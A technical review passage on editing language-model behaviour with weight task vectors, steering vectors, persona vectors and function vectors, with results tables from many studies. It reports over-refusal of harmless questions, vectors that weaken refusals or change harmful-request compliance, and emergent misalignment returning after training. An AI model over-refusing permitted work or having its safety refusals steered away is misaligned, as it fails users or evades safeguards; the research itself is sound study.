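If the aim is only to save storage, the specialists can be compressed separately instead of merged. Crisostomi also did this with 20 image specialists, using SVD to keep the strongest twentieth of each one's directions. Together the compressed specialists took up about as much space as two full models and kept over 99% of their accuracy, whereas the best 20-task merge of ViT-B/32 above is more than 10 points behind its specialists. Using compressed specialists requires knowing which task each input belongs to, but the standard image benchmark already supplies that information.

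## Adding and subtracting behaviours in language models

The vectors described so far mostly represented skills, like recognising traffic signs, and each skill had its own inputs. A behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, can affect almost any reply. A vector for such a behaviour has to change the model's response to inputs from every task, so weight disentanglement is the wrong standard for it. The aim is to change the manner of the replies without making their content worse.

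### Training towards a trait and away from it

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by subtracting the vector of a single fine-tuned model. Personality traits show why one model may not be enough. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten sets of dialogues, which display a high or a low level of each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Adding the resulting weight task vectors worked well. The trait score, which a GPT model assigned from an interview with the edited model, followed the scaling coefficient closely (correlation above 0.9). They then subtracted each vector at full strength from the unedited model, with these scores out of 5:

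| Vector subtracted | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High level of the trait | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low level of the trait | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a low-trait vector should raise the trait score, but it fell for all five traits in Sun and colleagues' figures. Their paper reports a rise. Some replies had turned into disclaimers like "As an AI, I do not have feelings", and the researchers suspect that subtraction also removed some of the model's general ability to hold a conversation. The averages fit that suspicion. Scores fell by 1.44 points after subtracting a high-trait vector and by 0.55 after subtracting a low-trait one. If the effects simply add, what the two vectors share lowers the score by about 1.0 point, and the trait itself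 shifts it by only about 0.45 in either direction.

Contrastive weight steering is meant to cancel the shared part. Fierro and Roger gave the method its name in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). It uses two copies of one model, the first fine-tuned towards a trait ($\theta_+$) and the second away from it ($\theta_-$). Any two weight changes can be split into a common part $c$ and an opposed part $b$:

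$$\tau_+=c+b,\qquad \tau_-=c-b,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha(\theta_+-\theta_-)=\theta+2\alpha b$$

A positive $\alpha$ adds the trait and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts it. If the two changes have the same length, their common part $c$ accounts for a share $(1+\cos)/2$ of each one's squared length, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between them. The ten personality vectors all had cosines above 0.3 with each other, so each shared roughly two thirds or more of its squared length with its opposite.

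Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had used the same design earlier that year in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, and trained the opposite model on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The two weight changes had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71, which corresponds to a common share of only 14–27%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, likewise take the difference between models trained on contrasting writing styles.

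After a helpfulness vector and a harmlessness vector were added to Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o rated the model 6.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 8.0 for harmlessness. Safe-RLHF, a reinforcement-learning method that trains for both goals at once, scored 5.9 and 8.4. The Safe-RLHF model refused 21% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the model with the added vectors. Negative coefficients reversed the effects, as expected, and adding the vectors caused little loss of performance on commonsense questions.

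Liang and colleagues also compared the full difference with the positive vector alone. The harmlessness score from their reward model was 1.27 with the positive vector and 3.25 with the difference. They applied both with a coefficient of 1, and at these cosines the difference is 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the positive vector, so some of the gain may come from the extra length.

Taking a difference can also leave mostly noise. With reinforcement learning in place of DPO, and training repeated with three random seeds, vectors for the same one-sided training had cosines of 0.87–0.93 across seeds, but the differences had cosines of only 0.21–0.26. The stable part was evidently what the two opposed models had in common, which subtraction removes. Models edited with these vectors refused about 70% of the harmless questions.

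### Computing a vector from contrasting prompts

The same idea works on activations, without any fine-tuning. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the residual stream for a prompt like "hate" from the residual stream for "love", at one chosen layer, and adds the difference back while the model is writing. The result is a steering vector. With a single pair, it also contains whatever else distinguishes those two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore averages over many pairs:

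$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h_\ell(x_i^+)-h_\ell(x_i^-)\big),\qquad h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the same multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the trait and one that does not, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the answer's position in layer $\ell$. The experimenters add $\alpha v$ at every position after the user's instruction. In one example, Llama 2 responds to the idea of eating only dessert at every meal by calling it a great idea when they add the sycophancy vector, and by recommending a balanced diet when they subtract it.

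Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors*, a project at Anthropic. Given a description of a trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions to the model), forty questions and a scoring guide. The model under study answers twenty of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations when answering under one kind and under the other. The remaining twenty questions are used for testing.

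Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied this pipeline to both ends of each Big Five trait. Subtracting a vector with a coefficient of 1 weakened its trait but seldom nearly eliminated it. On a scale from 0 to 100, "outgoing" fell from 45 to 23, "compassionate" from 91 to 72 and "calm" from 96 to 55. Adding vectors with a coefficient of 2 raised "careless" from 3 to 96 but "self-interested" only from 8 to 21. They attribute the smaller rise to the model's safety training.

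Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used the unmodified pipeline for sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in three models. Subtraction at coefficients up to 3 brought both traits below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40%. The models showed the traits in only 4–34% of cases before subtraction, so the test was fairly easy.

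They measured general knowledge for preventative steering but not for subtraction. Chen and Arditi had recommended preventative steering because it preserves scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The method adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, training shifts the weights less towards it. For each trait and model, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points over the range of coefficients. But the method only partly prevented the traits. Without steering, models fine-tuned on data that displayed a trait showed it 89–100% of the time. The strongest preventative steering still left sycophancy at 28–76% and hallucination at 70–95%.

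Compliance with harmful requests, an unrelated behaviour, changed much more. With the hallucination vector, the compliance rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. With the sycophancy vector, it rose slightly in Llama, from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the large changes show that safety can shift even when the MMLU score stays stable.

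Bas (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviours and found that trait expression first rises with the steering coefficient and then falls. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, extracted without reference to sycophancy, reduce it about as well as a vector made for that purpose. A successful reduction therefore does not prove that the vector represents the trait.

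### Weights and activations on equal terms

A steering vector amounts to a change in a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to put both methods in one formula. For a layer that receives $h$, the change in its output is

$$\Delta h=m\,(\Delta W\,h+\Delta b)$$

where $m$ is the coefficient. A steering vector has only the $\Delta b$ term, so it pushes every input by the same amount. An edit to the matrix $W$ pushes each input by an amount that depends on the input, so it can in principle make a model refuse a dangerous question without affecting a harmless one. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between the two kinds of change, but only to first order, so it may break down when the changes are large.

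Xu and colleagues trained a weight edit, a low-rank edit and a steering vector on the same examples, at the same layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They also computed a plain mean-difference vector. The "overall" score below, from the AxBench test, combines how strongly the replies express a given concept with how fluent and relevant they are:

| Change | Gemma: power-seeking (0–4) | Gemma: overall (0–2) | Qwen: power-seeking (0–4) | Qwen: overall (0–2) |
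|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 0.50 | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| Trained weight edit | 3.50 | 1.45 | 3.53 | 1.13 |
| Trained low-rank edit | 3.41 | 1.52 | 3.05 | 1.32 |
| Trained vector | 3.30 | 1.45 | 3.58 | 1.58 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.95 | 1.06 | 3.17 | 1.00 |

The trained vector performs about as well as the weight edits and has the best overall score in Qwen. The mean-difference vector is weaker than the trained vector in every column. Any advantage of contrastive weight steering over an ordinary steering vector may therefore come from training rather than from changing weights. However, the experiment covers only one layer, whereas contrastive weight steering usually changes the whole model.

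They also measured the trade-off between the trait and the quality of the text. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities that the model gives to two matched replies to a prompt, one with the trait and one without:

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Utility is high when the model is likely to write one of the two sensible replies rather than anything else. In all three kinds of edit, preference rose almost linearly at small coefficients and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. The proposed explanation is that a strong push takes activations outside the region that the later layers learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fit the data very well, but they have up to nine adjustable parameters and would probably fit many other smooth declines.

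Weight edits look clearly better than steering vectors in *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which compares methods for making models refuse particular kinds of request. Its contrastive weight edit changes only the output matrices of the small per-position networks in each layer. For requests about crime, the six edited models refused 71–87% of harmful prompts and 3–18% of harmless ones. With a steering vector instead, the models refused 65–90% and 22–68%, and every model refused more harmless prompts than it did with the weight edit.

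This comparison isn't quite equal either, because the steering vector represented refusal in general, while each weight edit was trained on one kind of request. When a classifier applied the vector only to suspicious prompts, wrongful refusals in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 1.8%, and the model still refused 82% of the harmful prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the classifier didn't help, and wrongful refusals stayed at 49%. Much of the steering vector's damage therefore seems to come from applying it to every prompt.

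Smaller interventions on weights or activations often do less damage. When Kasliwal and colleagues limited the weight edit to the components that matter most for refusal, under 5% of the model, wrongful refusals for crime in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 15.4% to 2.6%, while the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed almost the same. But wrongful refusals for sexual content rose from 3.8% to 7.2%. The restricted edits changed MMLU by at most 1.5 points in the two models tested, though one edit lowered accuracy on a test of precise instruction-following by 8.5 points. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds that steering only a few attention heads generally preserves more ability than steering the whole residual stream, but less consistently for harmful personas.

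Fierro and Roger reported that weight steering often generalised further to unfamiliar prompts than activation steering before general ability declined. Kasliwal and colleagues' restricted edits also worked on a set of disguised harmful requests, raising Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 32% to between 53% and 92%, depending on the edit. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the effects of steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits depended heavily on context, and described fine-tuning as more reliable for broad control.

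*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) is the largest comparison, covering 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often survived, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. No activation method produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The main advantage of a vector over a prompt was its adjustable strength, which made stronger effects possible.

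### Several behaviours at once

Liang and colleagues' experiment with four preferences makes it possible to check whether effects add. They started with the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, then added one for supportive counselling, one for honesty, or both. The last row is what the final combination would score if the separate effects of the two new vectors simply added up:

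| Vectors in the model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness + harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same + counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same + honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |
| *All four, if effects added* | 1.92 | 2.69 | 5.81 | −0.34 |

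The four predictions are close except the one for helpfulness, where the gain that came with the honesty vector disappeared once the counselling vector was also present. The counselling and honesty vectors each slightly lowered the other's score, but all four scores were still above the unedited model's.

When Sun and colleagues merged five personality vectors at once, the correlation between coefficients and trait scores averaged 0.58, compared with over 0.9 for single vectors. Randomly thinning the vectors with DARE raised it to 0.65. They attribute the lower correlation to interference between overlapping vectors. But they also kept each coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4, because instruction-following suffered when the five summed to more than 2. Coefficients for single vectors had gone up to 2.0. A narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference, because the same random variation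 in scores is then larger relative to the trend.

Merging can also weaken the edits. Kasliwal and colleagues combined two weight edits in Gemma-3-4B, one for refusing sexual content and one for refusing health advice. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 88% to 82% and from 53% to 40%, and wrongful refusals fell from about 6% to 1.6%. They describe this as better selectivity, but a weaker edit would also lower all three rates.

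The simplest sums of activation vectors work. Feng and colleagues added the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors, and scores for extraversion and agreeableness both rose. When they subtracted "compassionate" instead, extraversion stayed high and agreeableness fell. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that a vector for the output language combines well with one that weakens refusals, because the two are nearly orthogonal. Combining language with conciseness was less reliable at later layers, where their vectors are more similar.

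*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Li and colleagues' result from weights to persona vectors: the more two traits overlap, the less of the second vector is needed to produce both. In its experiments, subtracting the second vector worked when the traits were opposed but had little effect when they were closely aligned.

The angle between two steering vectors is a poor guide to their side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the pattern of these effects. In some pairs, steering behaviour A strengthened B, while steering B weakened A. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

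Text quality also declines as the combined vector gets longer, even if none of the behaviours conflict. Four equally long vectors at right angles add up to one twice as long as each. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) addresses both problems with learned gates that set how strongly to apply each vector at each token. The intervention then depends on the input, as the effect of a weight edit does, and is no longer a fixed sum.

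### Suppression and removal

Subtracting a steering vector can suppress a behaviour only while the steering is applied. Subtraction in weights lasts longer, but a lower score on a behavioural test doesn't show that the model has lost the capacity for the behaviour, since the model may only have become less likely to produce it.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning reverses a steering edit built into a model's weights. The steered behaviour reverted substantially in some cases, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, and never more than 2%. Across 20 runs, the amount of behavioural reversion was not significantly correlated with the amount of the edit reversed. Fine-tuning changed the edited direction 2.9 times as much as random directions, but mostly in ways that did not undo the edit, so the old behaviour apparently returned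 through a different mechanism.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes something similar for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data also produces bad behaviour elsewhere. Preventing a fixed set of internal features from growing during fine-tuning reduced the misalignment by up to 95%. The misalignment came back with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. But the training data kept pushing the model towards misalignment, so it may have learned the behaviour afresh.

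Neither experiment proves that the original mechanism survived the edit. Proving that would require training the edited model and a model that never had the behaviour on the same data. If the edited model learns the behaviour faster, the edit left part of the mechanism in place.

Recovering information without any training is more direct evidence that it was suppressed. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) studied models trained to forget particular information. A steering vector that counteracted the effect of this training restored some of the information, and control vectors restored much less. A vector at each layer can hardly contain all the forgotten facts, so at least some of them were probably still in the weights. No task vector was subtracted from these models, but the result shows that a change to the weights can hide information without erasing it.

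A behaviour with a single, well-defined cause should be easier to remove. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traced sycophancy in ten of eleven models to the strongest singular directions of one weight matrix. Shrinking those directions steadily reduced sycophancy, and amplifying them increased it. However, a model that can recover a behaviour through other weights could recover sycophancy too.

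## Summing function vectors to make new tasks

Function vectors determine which task a model performs, whereas steering vectors change the manner of its replies. For example, the input "hot" produces *cold* with one function vector and *chaud* with another. Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2023 and tested whether adding and subtracting them produces vectors for new tasks. Their main model was GPT-J (2021, 6 billion weights), and they repeated many of the experiments on GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and Llama 2 (up to 70 billion). Those models are long out of date, but later studies still mostly extract the vectors in the same way.

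### Finding the heads that carry a task

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 448 heads in total. To find the ones that carry information about the task, Todd and colleagues patched them one at a time into prompts with useless examples:

1. They ran the model on 100 ordinary prompts for a task, each with ten examples, and recorded every head's average output at the last token.
2. They made corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "Poland → Cairo, Egypt → Warsaw, France →". Such a prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer, but not the rule.
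3. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the ordinary prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, with $\tilde p$ as the corrupted prompt, $y$ as the right answer and $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ as the head's average output on task $t$, the effect is

$$P\big(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^t_{\ell j}\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde p\big)$$

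They averaged this over 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest averages. No head does much alone, and even the best one in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05. The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. They stay the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. With $\mathcal A$ as the set of chosen heads, the function vector is the sum

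$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^t_{\ell j}$$

Larger models need more heads, up to 100 out of 5,120 in the largest Llama 2.

To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the prompt's last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers (layer 9 in GPT-J). The heads come from several layers, but they all write to the same residual stream, so it makes sense to sum their outputs. Adding each head's average output at its own layer worked about as well.

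The search takes about 200,000 runs of GPT-J, one for each combination of head, task and corrupted prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, instead predict each head's output from its average attention between types of token, and choose the heads whose actual output differs most from the prediction. They use these differences as the function vector. This method requires only a single forward pass. It is about as accurate as patching even though it doesn't use the right answers, so function vectors apparently don't depend much on the rule for choosing heads.

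A sum over heads can hide opposing contributions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some function-vector heads support the right answer and others oppose it. One head in layer 11 contributed directly against the right answer on two rule-based tasks, but removing it lowered the right answer's score on antonyms. A set of heads that works well for one task may therefore work less well for another.

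### What one vector does

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on corrupted prompts and on zero-shot prompts, which contain a query but no examples. These are average accuracies (%) on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Corrupted prompt | With vector | Zero-shot prompt | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
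| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. GPT-J's 57.5% is therefore the share of its ten-example performance that the vector restores. Its accuracy on all queries could be lower, although removing this filter changed its results very little. The scoring also checks only the first token of each answer, so a long name can count as correct if only its first few letters match.

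Choosing which attention heads to use matters a lot on zero-shot prompts. GPT-J reached 57.5% accuracy when the function vector was added, compared with 9.5% when the average of the whole residual stream was added. On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the function vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B, though the vector had little effect on a few tasks in GPT-J, such as synonyms and sentiment.

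These results show where the model represents the task, but using function vectors doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. Each vector is averaged over 100 prompts with ten examples each, so it uses up to a thousand examples, and the search for attention heads uses more.

A function vector can also perform mappings that a word-vector offset cannot. If adding an offset $v$ took *big* to *small* and *small* to *big*, adding it twice would lead back to the start, so $v$ would have to be zero. The antonym function vector works in both directions. Similarly, a function vector for "next item" handles cycles, taking Sunday to Monday and December to January.

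The vector also does more than make a certain kind of word more likely. Todd and colleagues converted each function vector directly into word probabilities, which for capitals gave *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris* among the top words. They then built a new vector that favoured the same top 100 words by the same amounts. The new vector reached 58.1% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2%. Most of the antonym vector's effect therefore comes from computation it triggers in later layers.

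### Last-Capital from three other tasks

The composition test uses lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", four tasks have these answers:

| | Copy the word | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First word | Italy | Rome |
| Last word | France | Paris |

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for First-Copy, Last-Copy and First-Capital, and combined them to predict the fourth:

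$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}}=v_{\text{Last-Copy}}+v_{\text{First-Capital}}-v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

The formula is exact if each vector is a sum of a common part $c$, a part for the position and a part for what to do with the word:

$$(c+s_{\text{last}}+t_{\text{copy}})+(c+s_{\text{first}}+t_{\text{capital}})-(c+s_{\text{first}}+t_{\text{copy}})=c+s_{\text{last}}+t_{\text{capital}}$$

The formula has the same form as Ilharco and colleagues' analogies between weight task vectors. It leaves an error if the two parts of the task interact, so that naming the first country's capital involves more than "first" plus "capital".

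They repeated the test with seven other transformations in place of naming the capital. For each one, they compared the composed vector with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the target task, and with an ordinary ten-example prompt. The scores for GPT-J, this time on all queries, were:

| Target task | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
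| Last-Capitalize | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Last-Country-Capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Last-English-French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Last-Present-Past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Last-Product-Company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The composed vector beat the ten-example prompt on three tasks but did much worse on translation, past tenses and plurals. The score of 0.60 for capitals is well above the 0.20 that a model would get by naming the capital of a random country from a list of five.

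The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, which is odd because an exact formula would give equal scores. A possible reason is that GPT-J is bad at naming the last country's capital even with examples, so the vector extracted from those examples is poor, while the three other tasks may yield better vectors. But that doesn't explain the result on Last-Capitalize, which GPT-J does well.

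The results for Llama 2 make it easier to tell where composition fails:

| Target task | 13B: ten examples | 13B: extracted | 13B: composed | 70B: ten examples | 70B: extracted | 70B: composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Antonym | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Last-Capitalize | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last-Country-Capital | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
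| Last-English-French | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Last-Present-Past | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Last-Product-Company | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In the 70B model, the composed and extracted vectors scored within 0.04 of each other on seven tasks and within 0.08 on the eighth, about what the formula predicts. The composed vector scored only 0.17 on translation, but the extracted vector did no better, so the score is low because a function vector represents this task badly, not because of the sum. In the 13B model, the sum failed on capitals, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.73 for the extracted vector, so GPT-J's success on that task doesn't carry over to every model.

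The 70B results fit Todd and colleagues' idea that separate mechanisms select a word and transform it. But every test replaces "first" with "last", so none combines two transformations, such as naming a capital and translating it. The idea alone also can't explain why composition works better for capital tasks than for translation tasks, since both transform the selected word.

The composition tables also lack a control, because they don't show how well each separate part does on the target task. A plain capitals vector might well produce *Paris* for a list that ends in France, because France is the most recent country. This control matters because in Park and Cho's experiments on weights, a single related vector did almost as well as the full analogy.

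### Later tests on newer models

At least two later studies have tested composition on newer models, but both changed the test. In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined two transformations in Llama-3-8B, and trained their vectors instead of extracting them. For each task, they used gradient descent on ten input–output pairs to find the best vector to add at layer 4, with a penalty that pushes most of the vector's entries towards zero. They then added the vectors for two tasks and compared the sum with a vector trained on ten examples of the combined task.

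The last column below multiplies the two tasks' separate accuracies, which is roughly what to expect if the combined task needs both steps and they succeed independently:

| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector trained on the combined task | Product of separate accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Antonym in German | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Synonym in French | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
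| Synonym in German | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The high synonym scores are not evidence of composition, because the French for a synonym of "big" is often just the French for "big", so the translation vector alone could produce most of the correct answers. The antonym tasks do test composition, because the translation vector alone gives the wrong meaning and the antonym vector alone gives the wrong language. On those tasks the sums reached about three quarters of the product, so two transformations can add reasonably well, at least with trained vectors. The French figure is uncertain, with a spread of ±0.14.

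Nguyen and colleagues also report that their vectors easily beat ordinary prompting and function vectors on single tasks, but those baselines look faulty. Llama-3-8B scored 0.000 on English-to-French translation with ten examples, while the much older GPT-J scored 0.45 on the harder task of translating the last word in a list. The prompt format or the scoring probably disadvantaged the baselines.

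*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) also tests how trained vectors compose, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Training can find a vector that the model never forms when it processes examples, so results from trained vectors don't show whether extracted function vectors add in newer language models.

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Each synthetic picture contains six objects. The prompt names one, and the model has to name, for example, the object above it. The researchers extracted one vector each for above, below, left and right, then combined these vectors to find objects in diagonal positions, such as above and to the right.

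The weights come from one solved example, with a picture, a named object $x$ and the right answer $y$. Fu and colleagues try each of the four vectors on it and weight them by how much probability the model then gives to $y$:

$$w_t=\frac{P(y\mid x,v_t)}{\sum_{t'}P(y\mid x,v_{t'})},\qquad v_{\text{new}}=\sum_t w_t v_t$$

Adding $v_{\text{new}}$ while Qwen3-VL processed a new picture, using a prompt with no examples, gave 45.1% accuracy on the diagonal relations, compared with 28.7% for a prompt with four examples. In OpenFlamingo, accuracy was 16.8%, compared with 8.1%.

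OpenFlamingo's score doubled but is still lower than the 20% that guessing among the other five objects would give. Its four vectors have pairwise cosines of at least 0.90, so changing the weights hardly changes the sum. Qwen3-VL's vectors differ much more, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.56, and its score is well above guessing.

But even Qwen3-VL's 45.1% might not require combining relations. If every test picture has an object in each of the four diagonal positions, as the design suggests, a model that used only the relation "above" would have two candidates and could be correct half the time. Comparing the weighted sum with the best single vector would settle this. The task is also closer to blending than to composition in the sense of *Le Caire*, because the correct object partly satisfies both relations, and the model doesn't have to apply one relation to the result of the other.

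The strongest gains on single relations came from training. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the extracted vectors on 1,000 pictures while keeping the model frozen. This raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on pictures of unseen objects from 23.3% to 72.2%, compared with 21.3% for prompting with examples. The right vector could therefore trigger the task far more reliably than the extracted one did.

### Adding up examples of one task

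There is better evidence for addition within a single task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate function vector from each prompt and asked how the individual examples contribute to it. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example and the query, which gave one vector $v_i$ per example, and then fitted

$$v_{\text{prompt}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^n w_i v_i$$

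In Gemma-2-2B, the fitted sum had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and a mean $R^2$ of at least 0.875 (1 is a perfect fit). Adding the fitted sum to a zero-shot prompt restored most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

Some of this follows from how attention works. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from earlier tokens. Ignoring the query, if example $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the attention and its vector is $u_i$, the head's output is $\sum_i p_iu_i$. With only example $i$ available, the output is $u_i$. The sum would be exact if adding other examples changed neither $u_i$ nor the share each position receives.

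In a real model both can change, because attention shares depend on the whole prompt and each example's representation depends on the earlier ones. The fit is also strict, since Wang and colleagues use the same weight for each position across many prompts. The fit was worse when they used vectors from the wrong examples.

All the vectors in this sum represent the same task, so adding them is pooling. Todd and colleagues' average over 100 prompts is also pooling, and averaging the states of a Mamba model is the recurrent equivalent. Pooling results don't show that vectors for different tasks can be added. Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to how the vector forms, and leave open whether later layers respond to it linearly. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that in-context task vectors form through a similar sum, which would limit what one vector can represent.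 *Everything Everywhere All at Once* describes models that perform several tasks at once.

The weights depend on context most clearly when some examples are ambiguous. In a past-tense prompt, "let → let" could also mean "copy the word", while "make → made" could not. Wang and colleagues gave the model ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When they stopped the examples from exchanging information, those three received 32% of the attention, close to their share of the prompt. With the normal exchange, they received 61%. In prompts without ambiguity, where later examples tend to receive the most attention, the exchange mainly spread attention more evenly.

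To test whether communication between examples improves the vector, they separated its effect on where the heads attend from its effect on the content the heads collect. They took each from a run with or without this communication and measured the accuracy that the vectors from all four combinations gave. Changes in where the heads attend usually helped more, and more consistently, than changes in content, which sometimes did harm. Pooling vectors from separate prompts with fixed weights would lose the adjustment that context provides, so it should work less well when many of the examples are ambiguous.

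### One concept in several formats

A function vector also contains information about the form of the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors still worked after moderate changes of format. Across 20 other layouts, the vectors raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. The antonym vector was 67.7% accurate in sentences like "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". In all these cases, the model still had to write out the answer instead of choosing from a list of options.

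Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested larger changes in prompt format. They wrote prompts for seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 and clustered by format rather than concept.

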